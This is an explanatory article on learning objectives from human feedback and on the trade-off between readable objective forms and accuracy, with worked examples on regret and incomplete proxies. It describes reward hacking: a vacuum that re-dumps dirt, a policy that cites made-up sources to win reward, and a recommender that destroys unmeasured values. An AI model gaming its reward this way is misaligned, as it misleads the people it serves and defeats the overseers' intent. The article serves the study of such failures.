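# Readable but possibly wrong: restricting learned objectives to forms that people can audit

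## How machines learn objectives from people, and why the form of the objective matters

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm turns people's demonstrations, comparisons or corrections into an objective, a rule for scoring what a system does. In most present-day systems the rule is a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue. Some researchers therefore restrict the rule to a form that people can read, such as a logical formula, a decision tree, a short program or a written list of criteria, so that an inspector can examine the objective before the system acts on it. The risk is that no rule of the permitted form matches the *intended objective*, which is what the people concerned want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can write it down.

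### Why people do not simply write the objective down

Suppose an engineer instructs a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own dust container. It will dump the dirt back onto the floor and clean it up again, over and over. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) takes this example from a standard textbook and attributes the mistake to the requirement, which should have been based on how clean the floor is rather than how much dirt the robot collects.

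A *reward function* gives a number to each situation or step, and the system tries to maximise the total. A *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of situations and actions, such as a single run of the vacuum through a room. A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. The policy produces trajectories, the reward function scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy until its trajectories score higher. If the vacuum runs for six steps in a room with 10 grams of dirt on the floor, a reward of 1 per gram collected gives a total of 10 to a policy that collects the dirt and stops, and 30 to a policy that alternates between collecting and dumping it. If the reward is instead minus 1 for every gram on the floor at the end of each step, the first policy gets 0 and the second gets −30.

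The repaired reward is still not what the owner wants. A vacuum that starts at three in the morning or sucks up an earring still gets a perfect score. More terms can be added, but then somebody has to decide how much an earring counts against a gram of dust, and specialists turn out to be bad at choosing such weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to tune the reward function of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game. The researchers supplied the eight quantities that mattered, so participants had to choose only the weights. Five participants could see the totals that their weights gave to pairs of recorded flights. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of test landings on average. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's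 choices between the flights, and their agents averaged 63%. The size of the gap is very uncertain with groups this small, but participants in both groups adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average on this toy problem.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that trial and error was used to design the reward functions in all eight publications whose authors were willing to describe their process. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difficulty of designing reward functions to users, who often have only an implicit understanding of the task. It proposes learning the reward function from the user's feedback and then training a policy on it, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

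### Learning from demonstrations

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that does well under a given reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is at least roughly optimal. The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell (2000) identified in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since all policies then do equally well. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function that makes the demonstrated policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible, which can be found by linear programming.

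A machine could also copy the demonstrator's actions directly, without learning a reward function. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, argue for learning the reward function because it, rather than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a driver's wish to arrive soon without hitting anything still applies on a road with different bends, where repeating the same steering movements would be useless.

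Driving is also the example in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Drivers balance several goals against one another and could hardly say how much weight they give each. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, and gave an algorithm that searches for the weights. The algorithm guarantees a policy that does about as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown standard, though it may never recover that standard. This is enough for anyone who only wants a competent driver, but good driving doesn't prove that the weights are right, which should worry anyone who plans to read them to find out what the expert cares about.

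### Learning from comparisons

Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can perform the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the backflip. They used the feedback to train a *reward model*, which is a reward function learned from data, in this case a neural network.

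To get from choices to numbers, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the rewards over all the steps of clip $A$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

Suppose the current reward model gives clip $A$ a total of 3 and clip $B$ a total of 1. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that the person picks $A$ is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. If the person picks $A$, the penalty is $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.13$. If the person picks $B$, it is $-\ln 0.119 \approx 2.13$. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the sum of these penalties over all comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, converting a gap in points into a chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes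 by treating one answer in ten as random, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84.

Totals of 103 and 101 would have given the same 0.88, because only the difference between them counts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an instrument of absolute measurement. An inspector who finds a "3" in a learned objective therefore cannot tell whether 3 is a lot without looking at the alternatives' scores.

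Developers of language models use the same formula, with written answers in place of video clips. The reward model computes its score from a learned internal representation of the text, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) therefore treats the method as a form of regression. How well the model scores new answers depends on the pairs it was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if every rejected answer in the data was obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal and miss subtle differences in truthfulness.

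The Bradley–Terry formula also makes an assumption about how people choose, which can be wrong even when the reward function is fine. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) still calls the formula a standard assumption but concedes that it can be limiting. The paper also offers an alternative that treats preferences as noise-free when fitting rewards to them, which seems more natural when a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person.

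### The hypothesis class

Whatever evidence a method uses, it searches a *hypothesis class*, which is the set of all objectives it can output. An engineer fixes this class before people give any answers, and the method then uses their answers to pick one objective from it.

The engineer chooses which features of the world the objective may mention and how it may combine them. For an aircraft simulator, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) uses 30 features, chosen after consultation with aerospace engineers, including altitude, distance to another aircraft and roll angle. Early work often allowed only weighted sums of features, which the same paper describes as easy to interpret but too limited for complex tasks.

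Experiments tend to give the learner the features it needs. In the aircraft study, for example, the target rewards used only features from the list of 30 available to the learner. Muslimani and colleagues prove their theorems on the assumption that the class contains at least one reward function agreeing with every human preference in the data, and note that such assumptions are common in the theory of preference learning. Neither condition is guaranteed with real users. Leike and colleagues argue briefly that a suitable reward function always exists in principle, as long as acceptable behaviour is possible at all, because the function can reward the agent if and only if its history so far belongs to the set of acceptable histories. They add that a given reward model may lack the capacity to represent that function, or may need too much data to learn it.

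### One preference in four forms

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, set a simulated jet the task of chasing another without dropping below an altitude of 50. A simplified version of the pilot's objective is to stay above 50 metres, with closer to the target being better (the metres are only for illustration). Two hypothetical flights each last five steps. In the steady flight, the jet stays at an altitude of 80 metres and 60 metres behind its target. In the diving flight, it spends one step at 45 metres, 60 metres behind the target, and then four steps at 80 metres, 30 metres behind.

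**A logic formula.** Signal temporal logic is a language for statements about quantities that change over time; *ReasonSTL* (2026) gives its grammar. With $h$ for altitude, $d$ for distance, $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually", the preference might become

$$\mathbf{G}_{[1,5]}(h \ge 50)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[1,5]}(d \le 30).$$

The formula keeps the altitude rule strict, so getting closer cannot make up for a dip below 50. But it loses the general preference for being closer. Somebody had to choose the threshold of 30 metres, and a pursuer at 29 metres now counts the same as one at 5. The steady flight fails the formula because it never gets near enough, and the diving flight fails because it dips below 50. The formula therefore ranks them equal, although the first was only slow and the second was dangerous. Graded interpretations of such formulas exist, but under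 the ordinary one a formula is either true or false of a whole trajectory.

**A tree with three leaves.** A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions and ends in a number:

```
altitude below 50?
  yes: -150
  no:  distance 40 or less?
         yes: -30
         no:  -60
```

The threshold at 50 is exact, and the scores now roughly follow distance. Every distance within a leaf gets the same score, so a jet 400 metres behind scores the same as one 41 metres behind, and approaching doesn't improve its score until it crosses into another leaf. More leaves would make the steps finer but the tree longer. The steady flight scores −300 and the diving flight −270, so the tree ranks the dive higher.

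**Five lines of code.**

```
def reward(altitude, distance):
    r = -distance
    if altitude < 50:
        r = r - 100
    return r
```

In this program every metre affects the score, and the threshold is still exact. The steady flight scores −300 and the diving flight −280. The dive wins again because the jet loses 100 points for dipping but more than makes them up by being closer afterwards. Whether that is an error depends on whether "stay above 50 metres" meant never dipping below that height or hardly ever, which the English sentence leaves open. A reader can find the problem by working out the scores by hand, and changing 100 to 1,000 reverses the ranking. But the program can only refer to things that someone has turned into variables, so it has no line for "fly the way a good wingman would".

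A small **neural network** computes $\hat r(x)=v^{\top}\max(0,Wx+b)+c$, where $x$ lists the features and $W$, $b$, $v$ and $c$ hold the learned numbers. With 30 features and 64 units in the middle layer, it has 2,049 learned numbers. Given enough comparisons, the network can come close to both the drop at 50 metres and the slope in distance. It can also pick up preferences that nobody thought to name, if the features carry some trace of them. But none of the learned numbers directly states the 50-metre threshold. To find out how the network ranks the two flights, an inspector has to run it on them, and then on every other flight that might matter.

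The four forms cannot be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives and finds that several of them, including temporal logic, can each express a task that the others cannot. The second half of the formula above partly shows why. Getting within 30 metres once satisfies it, whereas if a reward depends only on the latest step, the agent collects it again at every step spent close by. A neural reward model that sees one step at a time has the same limitation, however large it is. Subramani and colleagues also argue that no form on their list is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

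### Auditability, verification and validation

*Auditability* is how reliably an inspector can tell from a learned objective, before anyone uses it, whether it matches the intended one. An objective can look tidy without being auditable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) observe in *STL* that researchers in formal logic seem to call a specification interpretable when its numbers have meanings attached and it is not too long. One published formula that they reproduce depends on whether a coordinate $z$ stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Every symbol in it has a meaning, but it is much harder to tell whether the rule is right. In their experiment, 62 people judged specifications in the same logic correctly only 45% of the time.

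The five-line program contains this kind of error. Its second line gives the highest possible reward at a distance of zero, which is a collision. Bewley and colleagues avoided this in their own version of the task by rewarding a distance of 20. Someone who thinks about aircraft while reading the line may well notice the error. A proof that the jet maximises the reward would not help, because the reward itself is wrong.

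Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks a system against a stated specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification is what people want. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, summarises them as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" Russell and colleagues explain that a verification theorem shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. Even when the theorem holds, the system can do harm if the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements are mistaken. Engineers cannot verify that the requirements are desirable, because "desirable" has no formal definition. Writing the objective as a logic formula or a short program makes verification easier,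 since it gives the prover something exact to work with. But the argument for readable objectives rests at least as much on validation, which a person has to do.

Reading the objective also does not show whether the agent's policy follows it. Leike and colleagues argue that a person who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for, but warn that an agent with a correct reward function may still behave badly if its training is inadequate.

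Choosing a hypothesis class is difficult because the properties that help the inspector tend to hurt the learner. For the chasing jet, the most readable class is weighted sums of altitude and distance, in which an objective is just two numbers. No such sum can express a floor at 50 metres, because a positive weight on altitude rewards climbing from 500 to 600 metres as much as climbing from 0 to 100, and a weight of zero ignores altitude. A tree can express the floor, a program can express the floor and the slope, and a network can express preferences that nobody has put into words, but each takes more work to inspect than the one before. A smaller class is easier to read but more likely to exclude the intended objective. When it does, some loss, called the approximation error, remains however much data people provide.

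## What a smaller class of objectives costs

### Approximation error and estimation error

A learned objective can be wrong because its class contains nothing better, or because the learner had too few data to find something better. Let $L(h)$ be the loss of an objective $h$, for example the share of new comparisons on which it disagrees with the people who made them. Write $L^*$ for the lowest loss that any rule could reach, $h_{\text{best}}$ for the best objective in the hypothesis class, and $\hat h$ for the objective that the learner picks. Then

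$$L(\hat h)-L^*=\underbrace{L(h_{\text{best}})-L^*}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{L(\hat h)-L(h_{\text{best}})}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

$L^*$ is rarely zero, because people contradict themselves and each other.

Removing objectives from a class can never lower the approximation error, since the best of those that remain is at most as good as the best before. It usually does lower the *estimation error*, the further loss from picking a worse member of the class because data are limited. In a class with a trillion members, some bad ones will fit a small set of comparisons by luck, and this is much less likely with a thousand. For a finite class $\mathcal H$ and a loss between 0 and 1, a standard result puts a number on it. With probability at least 95%, the loss measured on $n$ independent comparisons is within

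$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the true loss, for all members of the class at once. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use the same term. The estimation error is then at most twice this margin, because the chosen objective can look better than it is by one margin while the best one looks worse by another.

Suppose an engineer can choose between 1,000 short trees, the best of which has an approximation error of 0.10, and a trillion longer trees that include a perfect one. The guarantees on the total error are:

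| Class | 200 comparisons | 20,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short trees | 0.10 + 0.33 = 0.43 | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 |
| A trillion longer trees | 0 + 0.56 = 0.56 | 0 + 0.06 = 0.06 |

The short trees have the better guarantee when data are scarce, even though none of them is right. These figures are upper bounds, and actual errors tend to be much smaller. Large neural networks in particular often predict well from far less data than this counting suggests, so a larger class doesn't always mean a larger estimation error.

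The learner may also fail to find the member of the class that best fits its data. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training policies from mixed data, includes a separate term for this failure in its error bound. Readable classes are often harder to search. Semenova and colleagues point out that finding the most accurate small decision tree or rule list can be NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

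### The argument that simplicity need not cost accuracy

For many prediction problems, a readable class seems to have close to zero approximation error. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared methods for predicting from 23 features whether a borrower will default, using a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time, boosted trees (which combine many decision trees) 72.3%, and a single decision tree with seven leaves about 72%. FICO had released the data for a competition on explaining black-box models, and the organisers thought that no accurate model would be readable.

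Semenova and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They define the *Rashomon set* as all the models in a class that do almost as well on the training data as the best one:

$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}.$$

Here $\hat L$ is the loss on the training data, $\hat f$ is the model that minimises it, and $\theta$ is the tolerance. If the loss is the error rate and $\theta=0.01$, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman first applied the name to models, taking it from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people describe the same crime differently. The argument is that a large set probably contains some simple models.

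The proof starts with a complex class $\mathcal F_2$, such as deep trees, a simple class $\mathcal F_1$ inside it, such as shallow trees, and a measure of distance between functions. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within distance $\delta$. It then fits as many non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ as possible into the Rashomon set of the complex class. The centre of each ball is a good complex model, so by assumption the ball contains a simple model, which is therefore also in the Rashomon set. Because the balls don't overlap, these simple models are all different. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls.

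The argument also needs a smooth loss, so that nearby functions have similar losses. If moving a distance $\delta$ changes the loss by at most $K\delta$, then with $K=1$, $\delta=0.02$ and $\theta=0.05$, every model whose loss is within 0.03 of the best has its whole ball inside the set. But these assumptions already imply, without any counting of balls, that the best complex model has a simple neighbour whose loss is at most 0.02 higher. The proof depends mainly on the closeness assumption, and it doesn't show whether that assumption holds for a given readable class, which is what an engineer would like to know.

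A large Rashomon set is more useful as a hint when nobody can check how close the simple models are to the good complex ones. Semenova and colleagues consider a complex class of 100,000 models and a simple class drawn from it at random. If 1% of the complex models are good, 526 draws are enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability, and if 5% are good, 104 are enough. They concede that nobody would choose a simple class at random. Readable models could be spread more evenly through the complex class than a random sample, or they could all be clustered far from the good ones.

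Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates the argument with two conditions. The outcomes must be noisy, and the simple class must be able to approximate the larger one well. Noise makes complex models overfit, so the analyst sees poor results on test data and moves to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves one step of this argument for a form of linear regression, where adding noise to the inputs increases the share of good models.

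Rudin does not extend the claim to images and language. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so the labels have little noise, and complex networks perform much better than simple models. Rudin's simple models include trees that an algorithm has optimised as a whole and sums of curves with one curve per feature, as well as weighted sums. The CART algorithm of 1984 built its trees by rules of thumb, and Rudin thinks that Breiman mistook the weaknesses of that algorithm for weaknesses of trees in general.

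Learning objectives from comparisons of trajectories seems to meet the noise condition, because people's choices are inconsistent, and the inputs are often a table of named features, like the 30 in the aircraft study. So a small tree may well predict people's choices about a simulated aircraft as accurately as a network does. Comparisons of written answers fall somewhere between Rudin's two cases, because the labels are noisy but the input is text. Accurate prediction is most of what the user of a loan model wants, but a learned objective must also stay accurate when a system is optimised for it.

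### Low error on the data, high regret

In the usual theory, it should not matter which of several equally good and equally complex models one picks. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues state that this assumes the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A policy that maximises a learned objective breaks this condition, because it steers towards situations in which the objective is high, however rare they were in the training data.

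When Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature of the loan data, an external estimate of the borrower's risk, the loss of the boosted trees rose by 18% and that of logistic regression by only 2%. Scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% and left an additive risk model unaffected. Although these models are almost interchangeable as predictors, they would lead an agent to act differently if used as objectives. An agent maximising the logistic regression model would work on the borrower's debt, while one maximising the additive risk model would leave it alone. A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that a readable objective fits the data, but it also means that the data do not determine which objective is right.

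*Regret* is how much worse a policy does on the intended objective than the best policy would. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the learned and the intended score of a policy. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward and $r^*$ the intended one, both between 0 and 1. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of the reward model's training data and $D_\pi$ the distribution of what the policy produces. Then

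$$\Big|\,\mathbb E_{D_\pi}[\hat r-r^*]\,\Big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb E_{D_{\text{train}}}[w^2]}\ \cdot\ \sqrt{\mathbb E_{D_{\text{train}}}[(\hat r-r^*)^2]},\qquad w=\frac{D_\pi}{D_{\text{train}}}.$$

The last factor is the typical error on the training data. The weight $w$ is how many times more often a case occurs under the policy than in the data. If cases occur equally often in both, $w$ is 1 everywhere and the error stays as small as it was in training. The first factor grows as the cases the policy produces diverge from those in the data.

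Suppose that one training answer in 1,000 cites a source, and that all of these sources are made up. A reward model gives these answers 1 where the intended reward is 0, and correctly gives all the others 0.9. Its mean squared error is 0.001, so its typical error is only about 0.03. But the policy that maximises this reward always cites a made-up source. It produces such answers 1,000 times as often as the data did, so the average of $w^2$ is $0.001\times 1{,}000^2=1{,}000$ and the first factor is about 31.6. The bound is therefore $31.6\times 0.0316=1$. The policy reaches it, with a learned score of 1 and an intended score of 0, and its regret is 0.9.

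The faulty objective in this example could be written as a tree with two leaves, "cites a source: 1" and "does not: 0.9". Its shortness doesn't reduce its regret, but it gives an inspector a chance to ask why a citation should earn points whether or not the source exists.

Developers usually limit how far the policy can move by subtracting a penalty for departing from the original policy. The best policy then multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this exponential tilting. In the citation example, the flawed answers have an advantage of 0.1. Their share rises from 0.1% to 0.7% with $\beta=0.05$, and to 96% with $\beta=0.01$. The same small error can therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on how hard the policy optimises.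 Neural reward models show this too, as the intended score first rises and then falls during training.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that regret can stay high even when the class contains the intended reward and the learned reward's error on the data shrinks to zero. Its example has four actions and a reward that is a weighted sum of three features, with intended weights −1, 0.1 and 0.9. All but one of the comparisons are between actions 1 and 2, and the other is between actions 2 and 3.

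| Action | Features | Intended reward | Estimate after an unlucky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | about 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Actions 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so comparing them repeatedly reveals only that feature's weight. The learner's only information about the first feature comes from the single comparison between actions 2 and 3. Action 3 is better, but under the Bradley–Terry model the person picks action 2 about 27% of the time. When that happens, the estimate of the first weight turns positive and grows until it reaches the limit that Zhu and colleagues put on the size of the weights. The policy then picks action 1, with a regret of 1. The average regret therefore never falls below 0.1, however often people compare actions 1 and 2.

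This class is about as readable as a class can be, and it gives no protection by itself. But the mistake is a single wrong sign, so an inspector who knew that the first feature was harmful would immediately notice its positive weight.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to score each option pessimistically, by the low end of the range that the data allow. In their example, the regret then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that picking the option with the highest estimate is safe only if the data cover every option well, whereas a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well. Picking the highest estimate becomes riskier as the number of options grows. In an example from *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020), one action succeeds 99% of the time and all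 the others 1%. With enough rarely tried alternatives, at least one will almost certainly have a perfect record by luck, and a naive learner will prefer it to the good action.

A proxy objective can also be wrong because it matches the intended objective only while people behave as usual. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the intended one over the situations that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the intended reward lower than under the base policy. The paper tests this in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow. The intended objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but when the cars optimise average speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes become longer than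 under the base policy. Average speed is easy to read as an objective, and it seems sensible to anyone who pictures normal traffic.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that optimising a proxy can improve the intended reward if the policy is penalised enough for visiting different situations from the base policy. The penalty can be smaller when the proxy correlates better with the intended reward. In tests on four realistic tasks, penalising differences in situations worked better than the common practice of penalising differences in actions. However, the penalty prevents the policy from moving far from what people already do.

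Because error on the data is a poor guide, some researchers have looked for a better way to measure how close two reward functions are. *STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC, an earlier distance, can be small even when optimising one of the rewards gives high regret on the other. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that one of the STARC distances is small exactly when the worst-case regret is low. Computing such a distance requires the intended reward, so it is useful in experiments where the researcher knows that reward but cannot certify an objective learned from real people.

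Restricting the class of objectives changes how the learner fills in situations missing from the data. If rewards must be a weighted sum, a few comparisons at low altitude fix the value of altitude everywhere. This helps a great deal if the intended objective is a weighted sum, because it leaves little room for error. Otherwise, the learner extends the wrong pattern to every altitude, and the error doesn't show up in the comparisons. A flexible network has the opposite problem, since its output may be almost anything where it has no data. A restricted class can therefore have lower or higher regret than a network, depending on whether its restrictions are true of what people want.

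### Objectives that leave something out

A short objective mentions few things, so it may leave out part of what a person cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model what happens when an agent optimises such an objective. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes. The person's utility $U(s)$, which is the intended objective, is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s)\le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a lower limit $b_i$. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as possible.

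By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower limit. Suppose instead that one ended above its limit. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, so the old one was not the maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

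For illustration, suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts at (1, 3, 6.7, 6.7), with little revenue but high diversity and well-being. The best possible state is 5 for each attribute, with a total of 20. One route that the robot might take is:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 6.7, 6.7 | 4 | 17.4 |
| 3, 4.5, 5.9, 5.9 | 7.5 | 19.3 |
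| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.7, 3.7 | 12 | 19.4 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot passes through the best possible state and keeps going, because the proxy doesn't distinguish that state from any other point on the way up. Anyone who evaluated the system during the first half of the route would have seen the proxy and the utility rise together. The robot makes its worst trade at the end, when it gives up 2 points of diversity and well-being to gain the last 0.14 points of the proxy.

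Including more attributes in the proxy raises the final utility, but slowly. With these limits, a proxy that adds up $J$ of the four attributes ends with a utility of $10\sqrt J$, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. Even a proxy that leaves out a single attribute ends slightly below the starting utility of 17.4. From a poor start, however, an incomplete proxy can greatly increase utility. If all four attributes began at 1, optimising revenue and engagement would raise the utility from 4 to 14.1. Theorem 1 therefore shows where the omitted attributes end up, but does not prove that incomplete objectives do harm. How bad the result is depends on the starting point and the lower limits.

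Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. For every level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ must be *compact*, meaning here that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell paraphrase this loosely to mean that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. They prove that the condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy of this kind eventually drives utility below any chosen level, provided that the omitted attributes have low enough lower limits.

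One direction of the proof starts from a state with the highest proxy score among the possible states with a utility of at least $u$. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. From there, the robot can again lower an omitted attribute and raise a mentioned one, which gives a higher proxy score. The new state must have a utility below $u$, because its proxy score is higher than that of any possible state with a utility of at least $u$. So a robot that maximizes the proxy ends up with a utility below $u$.

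A two-attribute example shows how bad the trade can become. Suppose the utility is $x+y$, the possible states are those with $e^x+e^y\le 2$, and the robot starts at (0, 0) with a proxy that mentions only $x$. Then $x$ cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and approaches that limit only as $y$ falls. If $y$ can fall to −10, the robot lowers it to −10 and the utility ends at −9.3. If $y$ can fall to −100, the utility ends at −99.3, for an additional gain in $x$ of less than 0.0001. If the resource constraint is $x+y\le 0$ instead, this loss is no longer guaranteed, because the robot can trade one unit of $y$ for one unit of $x$ forever while the utility stays at 0. The states with a utility of at least −1 then form an endless strip, so the set is not compact.

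Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as a case of Theorem 2, but it fits Theorem 1 better. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only when that attribute is positive, so it violates the assumption about $C$ for negative values, and utility cannot fall without limit.

The theorems concern what an objective includes, whatever its form. They apply as much to a neural reward model that receives only revenue and engagement as inputs as to a one-line formula. In practice, a network that takes the posts themselves as input may detect diversity without anyone specifying it, so restricting objectives to readable forms tends to make omissions more common. It also makes them easier to find, since a reader can compare the list of terms with a list of things that matter. The same applies to rubrics with missing criteria.

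The theorems also assume that the proxy increases with every attribute it includes, which isn't true of some readable forms. If a logic formula requires only that revenue and engagement each be at least 5, the robot has no reason to push either to 7. But (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) satisfies the formula just as fully as (5, 5, 5, 5) does, so the formula removes the pressure to sacrifice diversity without protecting it. Protecting it would require another clause, and someone would have to measure diversity to enforce that clause.

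An omission of this kind can be invisible in the training data. Suppose that all the recorded comparisons come from weeks in which diversity and well-being stayed at 6.7 while revenue and engagement varied. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so the sum of revenue and engagement predicts people's choices as well as the full utility does. The two-attribute class therefore has zero approximation error on these data. A larger class could not learn the value of diversity from them either. An engineer can measure approximation error only on a particular distribution, and the robot's optimisation leads away from that distribution.

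### Changing the proxy along the way

The damage in the recommender comes from optimising the same proxy for too long. As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider making the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6.7, the robot can raise utility from 17.4 to at most 17.9, by increasing revenue from 1 to 2.26 while engagement falls from 3 to 2.26. This is safe but leaves most of the possible gain unused. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that making a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult.

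The other remedy is to let the person check the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a malicious or clumsy robot could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. The only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the ones in the proxy. They also assume that $U$ is concave and $C$ convex, which roughly means that each further unit of an attribute is worth no more than the last and requires at least as many resources.

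The person should then choose the attributes that matter most at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by *sensitivity*, the extra utility from an attribute per unit of resources it uses:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

In the recommender, the sensitivity to attribute $i$ is $1/(2s_i)$, so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue, about 0.17 for engagement, and about 0.07 each for diversity and well-being, so revenue and engagement are the right proxy. At (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7), it is about 0.14 for diversity and well-being and about 0.08 for revenue and engagement, so the person should switch the proxy to diversity and well-being. By Theorem 3, if the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, any efficient increase in it also increases utility, as long as the world stays close enough to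 where it was. The robot must therefore move slowly enough that the world changes little between checks.

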